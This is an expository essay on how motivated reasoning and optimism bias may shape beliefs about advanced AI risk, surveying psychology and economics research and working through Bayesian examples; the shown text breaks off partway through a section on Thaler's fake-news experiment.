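# Motivated reasoning and optimism bias in beliefs about the risks of advanced AI

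## Motivated reasoning, optimism bias and the beliefs about AI at issue

Motivated reasoning is gathering or weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion a person wants to reach. Optimism bias is the tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence supports or than later occur. Both ideas come from psychology and often appear in arguments about advanced AI, meaning systems that would match or outdo people at most intellectual work. People who fear such systems say that the unworried are avoiding an unpleasant thought, while the unworried reply that the fearful enjoy being part of a great drama. These are claims about why people hold their beliefs rather than about AI itself, so they need separate evidence.

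*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), by Alan Turing, contains an early version of the charge that beliefs about AI rest on motivated reasoning. One of the objections to thinking machines that it considers, which Turing called "heads in the sand", is that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. Turing thought that people seldom say this so openly, but that it affects most who consider the matter, because they like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation and in no danger of losing their commanding position. He guessed that it would affect intellectuals most, since they value thinking most. He considered the objection too insubstantial to refute and recommended consolation instead. His explanation of the objection's appeal was a shrewd guess, but he had no data to support it. It also did not settle whether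 machines can think, since they might be unable to even if many people believed so for bad reasons.

### What Kunda and Weinstein found

Much of the later research on motivated reasoning uses terms from Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of experiments in social psychology. Kunda defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. She distinguished accuracy motives, which are wishes to reach the right answer, whatever it may be, from directional motives, which are wishes to reach a particular answer. She proposed that both work through ordinary thinking, by affecting which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person calls up. People who want to be right use the ones that seem most appropriate, while those who want a particular conclusion use the ones most likely to yield it.

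The other half of Kunda's thesis, which gets less attention, is that people cannot believe whatever they please. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate onlooker, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can build it. Kunda used the phrase "illusion of objectivity" to describe how people who have looked for reasons don't notice that their search was lopsided or that a different wish would have led them to different reasons. In one experiment, she, Sanitioso and Fong led some students to think that extraversion was an advantage and others to think that introversion was. Both extraverts and introverts rated themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was the advantage. But in every condition the extraverts still rated themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts did, because the students' memories of themselves limited how far the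 wish could change their self-image.

To reach the conclusion they want, people also need evidence from which to build a case. Several experiments had found that people like a stranger more when they expect to go on a date with that person. One study did not find this effect among white men who expected to date a white woman, but they had learned little about her beyond her tastes in things like food and colours. Kunda thought this gave the men nothing from which to build a case for liking her. The evidence about advanced AI, by contrast, is plentiful, indirect and open to several interpretations, so people can build a respectable case for reassurance or alarm, whichever they want. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the field, also reports that motivated reasoning seems most common where information is ambiguous.

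Care and intelligence may not protect people much from motivated reasoning. Kunda suspected that when people want a particular answer, a strong wish to be right as well would often make their bias worse, because they would put the extra effort into better justifications. She added that nobody had seriously tested this. Hutmacher and colleagues describe the evidence since then as split, with some studies linking scientific reasoning ability to less motivated reasoning and others finding that able people use their ability to defend what they already think.

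Research on optimism bias began with a different observation. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how their own chances of experiencing 42 life events compared with those of their classmates. On the whole they rated their chances above average for the good events and below average for the bad ones, which Weinstein called unrealistic optimism. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) explain in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* that any one student may really be at lower risk than the rest, but the average of everyone's risk has to equal the average risk, so a group whose mean answer is "less likely than average" appears to have made a mistake. They also argue, however, that a statistical artefact can produce the same pattern in people with no bias.

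In Weinstein's second study, one group of students listed the factors that affected their own chances of eight events, and a second group read lists like these. The second group's optimism about those events fell significantly but did not disappear. Part of the students' optimism therefore seems to have come from forgetting that other people have advantages too, rather than from wishful thinking.

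Optimism bias is an error in the optimistic direction, whatever its cause. Motivated reasoning is a cause of beliefs, and someone can engage in it and still end up with a correct belief. Wishful thinking combines the two. It means raising one's probability for an outcome because one wants it, or lowering it because one dreads it.

### Why a comforting belief could be worth having

It is not obvious why a mind should work this way, since false beliefs lead to bad decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, give an economist's answer, which rests on anticipatory utility: the pleasure or distress that a belief about the future causes now, before anything has happened. In their model a person's happiness at any moment includes the enjoyment of present consumption, the memory of past consumption and the anticipation of what is to come. She takes her own beliefs as given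 and acts on them as well as she can. The beliefs themselves are whichever ones would make her happiest on average over her life. In symbols, they maximise

W = E[ (1/T) Σ Ê(U | s_t) ], summed over periods t = 1 to T,

where U is her utility over her whole life, s_t is what has happened up to period t, Ê is an expectation under her own, possibly distorted, probabilities, and E is an expectation under the true ones. Rosy beliefs raise the inner term through anticipation. They also distort her choices, and so worsen what she actually gets.

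A toy example, much simpler than the model in the paper, shows why some distortion makes a person better off. Let p be the true probability of a disaster, q the probability she believes, and d = p − q the difference. Her dread falls in proportion to d, which gives a benefit of a·d. The loss from acting on the wrong belief is (c/2)·d², because a decision based on a slightly wrong probability is nearly as good as the best one. The net benefit, a·d − (c/2)·d², is greatest at d = a/c. With p at 20 per cent, a = 1 and c = 10, the best belief for her is 10 per cent. If c is only 2, a/c is larger than p, so the best belief is zero. Brunnermeier and Parker describe the general result as a first-order gain in anticipation against a second-order loss in outcomes. In their model, a person can treat a possible event as impossible, but not an impossible event as possible.

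How much bias to expect in a belief depends on c, the harm a person suffers from being wrong. A translator who wrongly thinks her trade is safe from AI may pass up the chance to retrain and suffer for it later. Her opinion on whether AI will one day kill everyone changes almost nothing that she does and nothing that happens, so false comfort on that subject does her almost no harm. On this theory, we should expect more bias in beliefs that one person cannot act on, such as those about the fate of humanity, than in beliefs about next year's salary. But c includes only the harm that a person's own error does to that person. If millions of voters hold the same soothing belief because no voter is harmed by their own error, they may together get a worse policy, and no single voter's calculation includes that loss.

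Some outside evidence supports the theory. Brunnermeier and Parker point to experiments in which people report optimistic probabilities mainly when nothing depends on the answer, and to weather forecasters, whose predictions are very accurate. Bénabou (2014), in *Beliefs and Misbeliefs*, a lecture on the economics of the subject, similarly argues that motivated beliefs resist evidence but respond to what people stand to gain or lose by holding them. The model shows that a distorted belief would benefit the person who holds it, but it can't establish that a given belief arose this way. Someone who has never thought about AI also loses nothing by holding her opinion of it, and that opinion may be wrong in either direction.

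### Three ways a feeling can affect a belief

Kunda described how wanting a conclusion can lead people to believe it. A good demonstration of this has to make other explanations unlikely, as one of her own experiments did. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the health risk as serious. Heavy and light consumers among the men did not differ. Men presumably know as much about caffeine as women do, so a difference in prior knowledge is a poor explanation for the gap. The women who consumed a lot of caffeine differed from the other readers in that the article, if true, was bad news for them.

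People can also use a feeling as information. Under the affect heuristic, they judge how risky or beneficial something is by how good or bad it feels. Someone who finds chatbots creepy may therefore give a high estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, even though he hopes he is wrong. So dread raises estimates of the risk through the affect heuristic but lowers them through wishful thinking. A study that finds frightened people giving high estimates may have found neither effect, since people who think a danger is large have good reason to be frightened.

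A person can also avoid the subject by skipping articles and changing the conversation, and so never form much of a view. She may judge what little she has read fairly. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people on the whole preferred information that suited them, and a study that found the same preference in the diagnostic reasoning of clinical psychologists. However, the results varied a good deal between studies, and people sometimes seek out unwelcome information to argue with it. In a survey about AI, someone who avoids the subject would probably look uninformed or indifferent, and a researcher looking for confident denial would miss her.

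### Who would want to believe what

Beliefs about the risks of AI concern several questions, and an answer that is comforting for one may be unwelcome for another. The motives below are guesses based on people's situations, and confirming them would require evidence.

Most people who like their job would rather hear that it is safe from AI, while an employer who hopes to cut the wage bill would rather hear that it is not. People can act on beliefs about losing their own job more easily than on the other beliefs considered here, and events will correct those beliefs sooner. Anticipatory utility therefore gives the least reason to expect gross distortion in them.

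Harm to society includes problems such as disinformation, mass unemployment and the concentration of power. People who build AI systems, or rely on them all day, have an obvious interest in believing that these systems do more good than harm, but it is less clear what exactly they would be protecting. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss the same puzzle with a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy. He may resist the news because it spoils his enjoyment, or because being a coffee drinker is part of his identity. People who have distrusted technology companies for years have the opposite interest, because each new harm supports their distrust.

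Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims that people can no longer correct or stop. Turing's remark about humanity's commanding position applies directly, and most people would presumably find it comforting to think that machines will always remain tools. An engineer who works on keeping AI under control may instead find it most comforting to believe that the problem is grave but that people like her can solve it.

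Nearly everybody would prefer the probability of human extinction from AI to be low. Arguments about it often focus on P(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Weinstein's method can't show whether a low P(doom) is optimistic, because nobody can be at less than average risk of an event that kills everyone. There is also no record of past cases to compare the estimate with. Calling a low P(doom) optimistic in the technical sense therefore requires an independent view of what the evidence warrants, which is what people disagree about.

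Beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive are the hardest of these to classify as optimistic or pessimistic, because which date is comforting depends on what the person expects to follow. Someone who dreads the technology will hope it is far off, while a patient with an incurable illness may hope it comes soon enough to find a treatment. Founders raising money have a reason to say it will come soon, and a student ten years from finishing her training has a reason to hope it comes late. Researchers who score either early or late dates as optimistic are therefore assuming they know what their respondents want.

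Motivated reasoning can also favour bad news. In *Mindful Economics*, Benabou and Tirole (2016) list reduced anxiety, moral self-esteem and social identity among the needs that beliefs can serve. A frightening belief can serve the last two as well as a cheerful one. A person who holds that AI threatens humanity may gain a reputation for seeing the danger early, friends who see it too, and work that feels more important than any other. The belief also brings dread, and whether the benefits outweigh it will differ from person to person. Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies how people judge risk, writes in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that some researchers have found expert scientists bending their evaluation of evidence towards conclusions they would find exciting, which are not necessarily comforting ones. Kahan also warns against detecting the bias only in people who disagree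 with us.

Pessimism can be a form of self-protection. Shepperd, Findley-Klein and colleagues (2000), in *Bracing for Loss*, told students that some of them would receive an extra university bill because of a billing error. Unlike better-off students, those who were short of money consistently predicted that they would be billed. Unexpected bad news hurts, so the students who could least afford the bill braced for it. By analogy, someone might give a high P(doom) partly to avoid being caught off guard. However, the bill was immediate and personal, so the effect may not carry over to a risk that is remote and shared by everyone.

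### Wrong, motivated or unjustified

Hutmacher and colleagues consider three basic questions about motivated reasoning still open after decades of research: what triggers it, which mental processes produce the biased judgement, and how researchers can tell that a motive, rather than something else, caused it. The third is the hardest to answer for beliefs about AI, because what people want to be true is often what they already believed. Explanations based on motives and on prior beliefs then predict the same answers, a problem known as observational equivalence.

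They also point out that experiments can show how people evaluate evidence but cannot settle how people should evaluate it. Suppose a person scrutinizes a study more harshly when it contradicts her view. By one standard of rationality, this is sensible if she had good grounds for that view, because a study that conflicts with much other evidence is more likely to be flawed. By another, she should judge a study's methods without regard to its result.

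People who accuse others of motivated reasoning about AI thus tend to conflate three separate questions: whether the belief is wrong, whether a motive caused it, and whether it is unjustified. Answering the first requires looking at AI and at what happens. The second requires evidence about the believer, ideally from an experiment that changes what people want but not what they know. The third requires examining the believer's current reasons against some standard. A man who decides that nobody will ever build superhuman machines because he cannot bear the thought of them may turn out to be right. A forecaster with nothing at stake may be badly wrong because her data were poor. A researcher who took up AI risk because she liked the people who worked on it may since have found arguments that would convince someone who had never met them.

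## Theory: why biased and unbiased thinkers can give the same answers

In one simple model of motivated reasoning, giving someone evidence and watching how she responds cannot show whether a motive shaped her belief, because for every biased thinker there is an unbiased one who would give the same answers to the same evidence. The explanation starts with how a person who wants only to be right would change her mind.

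### Bayesian updating

The standard account of this is Bayesian updating, which is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The odds before the evidence express the person's prior, the probability she gives a claim before she sees that evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose researchers report that an AI system deceived its testers, and she thinks such a report is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Her likelihood ratio is then 3, so if her prior for catastrophe was 20 per cent, her odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75. Dividing the odds by one plus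 the odds gives her new probability, 0.75/1.75, or about 43 per cent.

Bayes' rule specifies how to combine a prior with a likelihood ratio, but not what either number should be, so two people can follow it perfectly and still disagree.

### Little's equivalence result

In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, the political scientist Andrew Little (2021) claims that anyone with a directional motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary person without the motive who would hold the same beliefs after seeing any piece of evidence. The claim is a theorem about a particular model, and Little (2022) restates it in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*.

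In the model, the world may be in any of n states. Let q_i be the probability that an accurate thinker with the same information would give to state i, p_i the probability that the motivated person ends up with, and v_i how much she likes believing in that state. She holds the beliefs that maximise

Σ v_i p_i − Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i).

The first sum is the pleasure she takes in her beliefs. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is zero when her beliefs are accurate and grows as they drift away, so it represents the accuracy motive. At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one state to another gains her nothing, which means that v_i − log(p_i / q_i) must be the same for every state. It follows that

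p_i = q_i e^(v_i) / Σ_j q_j e^(v_j).

The biased thinker multiplies each accurate probability by a factor that is larger for more pleasant states, then rescales the results so they add up to one. With only two states, catastrophe and no catastrophe, this multiplies the odds of catastrophe by a single number. If believing in catastrophe is worth 0.69 less to her than believing in safety, that number is one half.

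In the earlier example, the report about the deceptive AI system triples an accurate thinker's odds, so a prior of 20 per cent (odds of 0.25) rises to 43 per cent (odds of 0.75). For a motivated thinker with the same prior, comfort halves those odds to 0.375, so he says 27 per cent. An unbiased thinker who began at 11 per cent (odds of 0.125) would also triple her odds, to 0.375, and say 27 per cent.

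Asking both of them before they read the report would not show which one is biased. Comfort had already halved the motivated person's odds from one to four to one to eight, so she would also have said 11 per cent. Their answers would still match after any further evidence, because halving the odds and then tripling them gives the same result as tripling and then halving. In the general model, Bayes' rule multiplies each state's probability by the likelihood of the evidence in that state, and the motive multiplies it by e^(v_i), so the motive's factor can always be treated as part of the prior.

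The same arithmetic applies to a bias towards alarm. If a taste for drama doubles the odds, the person with the 20 per cent prior ends at 60 per cent, the same answer an unbiased thinker would reach from a prior of 33 per cent.

Little concludes that comparing how people with different priors or party loyalties respond to information has no value for detecting motivated reasoning. A Bayesian explanation for someone's answers also does not rule out a motive, since in this model every motivated reasoner's answers have such an explanation.

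### Disagreement, stubbornness and harsh scrutiny

An unbiased person can read evidence of AI risk and barely change his estimate, though people in arguments about AI often treat this as proof that an opponent does not want to know. Someone who starts at 1 per cent and gives the report the same likelihood ratio of 3 ends at only 3 per cent, while someone who starts at 20 per cent ends at 43, although both have tripled their odds. Unbiased people can even move further apart after reading the same thing. If one starts at 11 per cent and another at 50, they end at 27 and 75, and the gap between them grows from 39 percentage points to 48.

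Harsher scrutiny of unwelcome findings can also arise without any motive, even though it looks like stronger evidence of bias. Suppose a reader with no preferred answer gives catastrophe a 20 per cent chance and thinks a certain expert equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable expert would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if catastrophe were coming and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. An unreliable one would issue a warning half the time in either case. If the expert issues a warning, Bayes' rule raises the reader's probability of catastrophe to 37 per cent and lowers her trust in him from 50 per cent to 34. If he offers reassurance, her trust rises to 60 per cent. She trusts him less after a warning because he has told her something she thought unlikely.

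Suppose instead that she does want comfort, and that this halves her odds of catastrophe. She then ends at 23 per cent, and her trust in the expert drops to 27 per cent, even though she has no feelings about him. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (Little 2019) describes this kind of spillover with an earlier and slightly different model. In its example, someone who likes a politician sees a newspaper accuse her of corruption and decides that the newspaper is biased. He cares only about the politician, but he can't keep both a good opinion of her and a coherent view of the world without thinking worse of the newspaper. An unbiased reader with a prior of 11 per cent would also arrive at 23 per cent for catastrophe and 27 per cent for trust, so low trust in the expert is not by itself a sign of motive.

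### Trusting different sources

Researchers face the same difficulty with climate change, even though they have far more data than for AI. Many political scientists attribute the divide between American Democrats and Republicans to directional motives. In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2018) argue that most of the evidence fits another explanation equally well: people may all be trying to get the answer right but differ in which sources they find credible. Bayes' rule allows two people to give the same report different weights.

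One of their examples is an experiment by Bolsen and Druckman, who told people that scientists agree humans are causing climate change. The message increased belief among Democrats and among Republicans who knew little about the subject, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. Perhaps knowledgeable Republicans rejected the message because it was unwelcome. Or they may already have had little trust in climate scientists, in which case the message should not have changed their beliefs much.

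Even a message that backfires is not clear evidence of directional reasoning. Zhou showed Republicans one of eight messages in favour of government action on climate change. None raised their support and three lowered it. Druckman and McGrath point out that someone who believes a speaker is knowledgeable but has opposing interests may sensibly do the opposite of what the speaker advises. They argue that researchers have little clear evidence on whether directional reasoning is rare. The explanation matters in practice because a communicator could win over a distrustful audience that wants to be accurate by using a source it finds credible, whereas a motivated audience would need a reason to stop wanting its conclusion.

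The same argument applies to AI. When the head of an AI company warns of catastrophe, one listener may trust the warning because the speaker knows the technology from the inside, while another may hear a salesman exaggerating the power of his product. Both may be reasoning honestly. However, motives can also affect whom people trust, as with the reader who judged the expert less reliable because it was comforting to do so. Differences in trust are therefore an alternative explanation to motivated reasoning, but they do not rule it out.

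Druckman and McGrath also warn against inferring people's motives from their conclusions. In a study by van der Linden, a video promoting a climate conspiracy made both liberals and conservatives less likely to believe in the scientific consensus. Both groups processed the information in the same way, whatever their likely prior views.

### What a bias is a departure from

Calling a judgement biased implies a standard that it falls short of. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, compare how psychologists and statisticians use the word, and stress that measuring a bias requires a model of the optimal answer. In statistics, a method's bias is its average error over many uses, so one wrong answer does not show that the method is biased. A biased method can also be more accurate than an unbiased one, because the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the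 variance, which measures how widely the answers scatter. A forecaster whose answers are right on average but have a standard deviation of 10 points has an average squared error of 100. One whose answers average 5 points too low, with a standard deviation of 5, has an average squared error of 50.

Hahn and Harris also distinguish what a proper model predicts from what an experimenter intuitively expects. An experimenter might well assume that fair-minded people who read the same report will move closer together. The experimenter would then count it as bias when the pair moved from 39 to 48 points apart, even though both had updated correctly.

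*Bayesian or biased?*, a study of political beliefs, compared what people believed after receiving information with a calculated benchmark, what an unbiased Bayesian would have believed. More analytic thinkers came closer to the benchmark, and there was little sign that their ability made political bias worse, although some of the work that Hutmacher and colleagues review suggests it would. Nobody can calculate such a benchmark for the probability that AI causes human extinction without first settling the priors and likelihood ratios that people disagree about.

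### Kahan and the weight of evidence

In Cultural Cognition's *Key Insight*, a post on his research project's website, the law professor Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning by contrast with a bare Bayesian model. In his account, the motive is attachment to a group that forms part of a person's identity, and it affects how much weight she gives to evidence. In terms of the odds rule, the motive changes the likelihood ratio, whereas in Little's formula it can be mistaken for part of the prior.

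A person who starts at 20 per cent and gives the report about the deceptive AI system a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 3 reaches odds of 0.375, or again 27 per cent, but her answer before the report was different.

| Thinker | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, prior of 20% | 20% | 43% |
| Prior of 20%, comfort halves the odds throughout | 11% | 27% |
| Unbiased, prior of 11% | 11% | 27% |
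| Prior of 20%, gives the report a ratio of 1.5 | 20% | 27% |

Surveying people only once cannot distinguish the last three. Surveying them before and after they read the report identifies the person who gave it less weight, so Kahan's kind of motive is easier to detect than one that works like a prior. But the survey can't show why she gave the report less weight. She may have been protecting her group's position or had an ordinary reason to doubt the researchers.

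Kahan tests for motivated reasoning by checking whether the weight people give evidence depends on the conclusion it supports. *Proof of ideologically motivated reasoning*, another post from the Cultural Cognition project, discusses an experiment that touched on abortion and gay rights. People on both sides were equally prone to assess the evidence in ways that suited their ideology, however strongly they felt about it, and the post treats this as strong evidence that motivated reasoning is symmetrical. The result is better evidence of motivated reasoning than disagreement alone, but here too wishes and prior beliefs tend to coincide, and surprising claims lower even an unbiased reader's trust.

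### Where the equivalence breaks down

Little's theorem assumes that people take pleasure in states of the world and that this pleasure grows in proportion to the probability they give to each state. Bronnikov (2025), in *(Politically) Motivated Information Acquisition*, notes that if people care about other features of their beliefs, it is easy to find cases with no Bayesian equivalent. He thinks the original assumption is more natural. A citizen may like believing that there will be peace, but is unlikely to take satisfaction in a probability of war of exactly 0.87.

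A preference for certainty is a plausible exception. Little models it as a dislike of spread-out probabilities, which raises the accurate odds to some power. If the power is 2, a report with a likelihood ratio of 3 multiplies the person's odds by 9, and a change of prior can't reproduce that effect.

The result also depends on how the model penalises inaccuracy. In the earlier toy example of anticipatory utility, the bias towards comfort put a person's estimate a flat 10 percentage points below the true probability. Someone with that bias would say 10 per cent before the report and 33 per cent after it, whereas an unbiased thinker who started at 10 per cent would reach only 25. The comfort-seeker would therefore seem to overreact to bad news. A researcher who knew that the correct likelihood ratio was 3 could spot the discrepancy, but one who did not might conclude that she found the report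 more convincing and assigned it a ratio of about 4.4.

The most direct way to tell biased thinkers from unbiased ones is to change people's motives without changing their information. If an experimenter randomly chooses who will gain from a conclusion, the two groups should have the same priors on average, so a difference in their beliefs needs another cause. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that scholars now mostly agree that a test has to manipulate the motive, but argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly. The manipulation must not also convey information. For example, people told to defend a claim may infer that it has some merit. In studies of beliefs about AI, an experimenter could randomly give some people a small financial stake in a forecast, but could hardly do the same with a fear of extinction.

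Researchers can also test for motivated reasoning by varying the order in which people receive information. Bayes' rule combines evidence by multiplication, so a person who learns the same facts in a different order should reach the same belief. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, build a model in which people are more likely to ignore or forget news if they know that it is unwelcome when it arrives. For example, two employees might read the same reports about which jobs AI will replace. One already knows that her firm is about to move her into a threatened job, and the other learns of her own move afterwards. If the first pays less attention to the worst reports, the two will hold different beliefs despite having received the same information. Ordinary memory can also produce order effects, because people remember the beginning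 and end of a list best, so a study that varies the order needs further checks to rule this out.

An order test would miss the motive in Little's original model, because that motive acts only on the prior and doesn't filter evidence. Drawing on Little (2025), *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating*, Little and Nunnari say that such a motive is nearly impossible to detect by any design, since it leaves every later response to evidence unchanged. They seem to mean designs that measure how beliefs change. Random assignment compares the beliefs themselves, and Little cites experiments in which it shifted what people reported. Little and Nunnari add that a motive of this kind does less harm in the long run, because enough evidence overwhelms it. With a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the accurate thinker who started at 20 per cent reaches 99.6 per cent and the comfort-seeker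 reaches 99.2 per cent. This eventual agreement is of little use when the decisive evidence would be the catastrophe itself.

Experimenters can also set a problem whose correct answer they know. A message that is right three times out of four has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.25, or 3. The experimenter must also fix the prior, because a comfort-seeker who supplies her own and goes from 11 to 27 per cent has tripled her odds, as she should. For example, the experimenter could draw a ball from an urn in which 20 of the 100 balls are red and make red the unlucky colour. After a message that the ball is red, the correct answer is 43 per cent, so an answer of 27 per cent is a mistake.

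Even then, the mistake need not come from a motive. Little notes that people often underweight new information in general, a habit psychologists call conservatism, and this could also produce an answer of 27 per cent. The two kinds of thinker respond differently to good news. After a message that the ball is not red, the correct probability of red is 8 per cent. The conservative thinker adjusts too little and says 14 per cent, while the comfort-seeker adjusts too much and says 4. Little and Nunnari object that such designs sacrifice realism, because news about the world seldom comes with a known chance of being true.

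Finally, a motive may affect whether people look at the evidence at all. In Bronnikov's model, a person who knows that she shades her beliefs towards comfort is reluctant to get information, especially precise information, because it leaves her less room to believe what she likes. She will turn down free information that someone who cared only about accuracy would accept. A person who is unaware of her motive has no such reluctance and reads whatever is freely available, so avoidance could at best reveal people who are partly aware of their bias.

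## Controlled experiments on wishful thinking outside AI

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 people that used electric shocks and small sums of money to vary what participants wanted to be true. In one experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped patch on a screen for 150 milliseconds, then judged whether its stripes leaned left or right. Before each patch appeared, they learned which tilt was dangerous. If the patch leaned that way, they had a one-in-three chance of an electric shock to the wrist within the next few seconds, at a strength they had earlier rated as painful. Their answers did not affect whether they were shocked, and accurate answers earned money, so they did best by reporting what they saw.

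Participants correctly identified 72.3 per cent of the safe patches and 68.6 per cent of the threatening ones. Engelmann and colleagues measure wishful thinking by this gap in accuracy.

The gap points to a motive because the researchers switched which tilt signaled the threat. The same left-leaning patch was dangerous in some trials and harmless in others, and only the direction the viewer would like it to lean changed. A habit of answering "left" would affect both kinds of trial and cancel out. Differences between people's priors, the obstacle in Little's equivalence result, also cancel out because the comparison is between one person's answers under two conditions.

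The other experiments took place online and replaced the shock with a loss of money.

| Experiment | People | What they had to identify | What they stood to lose | Accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one patch | Nothing, but risked a shock | about 4 points |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one patch | 10p or £5 | about 17 points |
| 3 | 426 | Overall lean of eight patches | £1 | about 4 points |
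| 4 | 407 | Majority colour among 100 dots | £1 | about 8 points |
| 5, loss version | 300 | Tilt of one patch | 50p | about 14 points |
| 5, gain version | 300 | Tilt of one patch | The chance to win 50p | about −5 points |

Across the first four experiments, people were right about 78.1 per cent of the safe patterns and 69.8 per cent of the threatening ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over guessing. Engelmann and colleagues warn that the size of the effect depends so much on the setting that their results probably can't be used to predict it in any particular application.

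The gap in accuracy between safe and threatening patterns does not seem to come from fear making people less accurate overall. In the dot experiment, accuracy with no threat present was almost identical to the average across safe and threatening patterns, and in the second experiment the difference was only 2.7 points. The gap does not seem to come from people believing that their answers controlled the losses either. It was 8.3 points among the 81 per cent who correctly said afterwards that only the pattern mattered and 9.7 points among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. People in the shock experiment also placed bets on how sure they were, and these were biased about as much as their answers.

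### Ambiguity, stakes and effort

Engelmann and colleagues took their predictions from a model close to Brunnermeier and Parker's. In this version, a person who shifts her belief to reduce her dread not only risks losing the prize but also spends mental effort on deceiving herself. The difference between her belief in the right answer when the pattern is safe and when it is threatening works out as

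W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ),

where Z is how bad the shock is, q is its probability if the threatening pattern appears, σ is how much the anticipation troubles her, M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is the difficulty of deceiving herself, which rises as the pattern becomes clearer. Wishful thinking should therefore increase with the threat and decrease with the prize and the clarity of the evidence.

The prediction about clarity held in all four experiments that tested it. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2.5 points for the easy and medium patterns and about 8 for the hardest. The prediction about the threat had weaker support. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 raised anxiety from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, but widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

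In the second experiment, a larger prize for accuracy did not reduce the gap, which was 16.6 points when a correct answer could earn 10 pence and 17.0 when it could earn £8. People took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder for the larger prize, but the picture had already disappeared, so they could not look at it more closely.

The dots in the fourth experiment stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, so people could count them. The larger prize still did not detectably reduce the gap across the whole group, but it did among the 38 per cent who said they sometimes counted. The 9 per cent who always counted were right 88 per cent of the time and had no significant gap. This evidence is weaker than the main result because people chose whether to count, and those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

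Engelmann and colleagues suggest that people do not weigh the comfort of a belief against what they might lose by holding it. In their revised model, people can deceive themselves freely, but only up to a limit, and better evidence lowers that limit. A prize for accuracy reduces self-deception only if it leads people to get better evidence.

This changes which beliefs about AI we should expect to be biased. Under the theory of anticipatory utility, high stakes should make the translator more realistic about her own job than about human extinction. If the revised model is right, high stakes protect her from wishful thinking only if they lead her to look for more evidence and that evidence is clear. However, the stakes in these experiments were small. Engelmann and colleagues estimate that wishful thinking in the second experiment cost people about 87 pence each, and a threat to someone's career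 might discipline her thinking more than such a small loss does.

### Losses and gains

Most earlier laboratory studies of wishful thinking offered people a gain, and their results were mixed. Engelmann and colleagues cite a study by Coutts that found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and one by Mayraz whose positive result later researchers could not replicate. They also cite a meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl, which found that people tend to predict the outcome they want but found no such effect on the probabilities they state. A person might therefore predict that AI will not cause a catastrophe, yet give an unbiased estimate of the probability.

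The fifth experiment compared losses with gains. Half the participants began with £16 and lost 50 pence each time one of the patterns appeared. The others began with nothing and won 50 pence each time one appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8, but people in the loss group reported more anxiety and less excitement. The loss group also showed wishful thinking of about 14 points, while the gain group leaned slightly the other way, doing about 5 points better on the patterns that won them nothing.

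This apparent pessimism may have been insurance. Someone who says she saw no gain can still win the accuracy bonus when she misses the 50 pence. The effect was small and not significant among people who described themselves as risk-seeking, which fits this explanation. Insurance can't explain the result for losses, because there it would give people a reason to say they saw the threatening pattern.

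If dread drives wishful thinking more than hope does, wishful thinking should affect beliefs about an AI catastrophe more than beliefs about AI curing diseases. However, the experiment changed only how a 50 pence payment was described, so its result may not apply to patients waiting for a cure, who have more to gain.

Most people showed some wishful thinking, but others were more likely to see the pattern they feared. When the researchers split each person's trials in half, wishful thinking in the two halves correlated at about 0.5, so it seems to be a fairly stable trait, at least within a session. Among those who found the instructions easy enough to follow, people who said they tend to expect the worst showed less wishful thinking. This fits the idea of bracing for bad news, which Shepperd and colleagues studied with the university bills.

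### Messages that carry no information

Experimenters can randomly assign some motives, for example by attaching a shock to a pattern, but they can't randomly assign party affiliation. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2022) studied motives that people already have. He sent participants messages from which an unbiased person could learn nothing about whether the source was honest, so unbiased inference could not explain any difference in trust.

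Americans recruited online answered factual questions, such as what the murder and manslaughter rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. For each question, they gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then got a message saying whether the correct answer was above or below their guess. A computer chose the source of the message at random, either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants weren't told which source it was. They estimated how likely it was to be True News, and earned more for accurate estimates.

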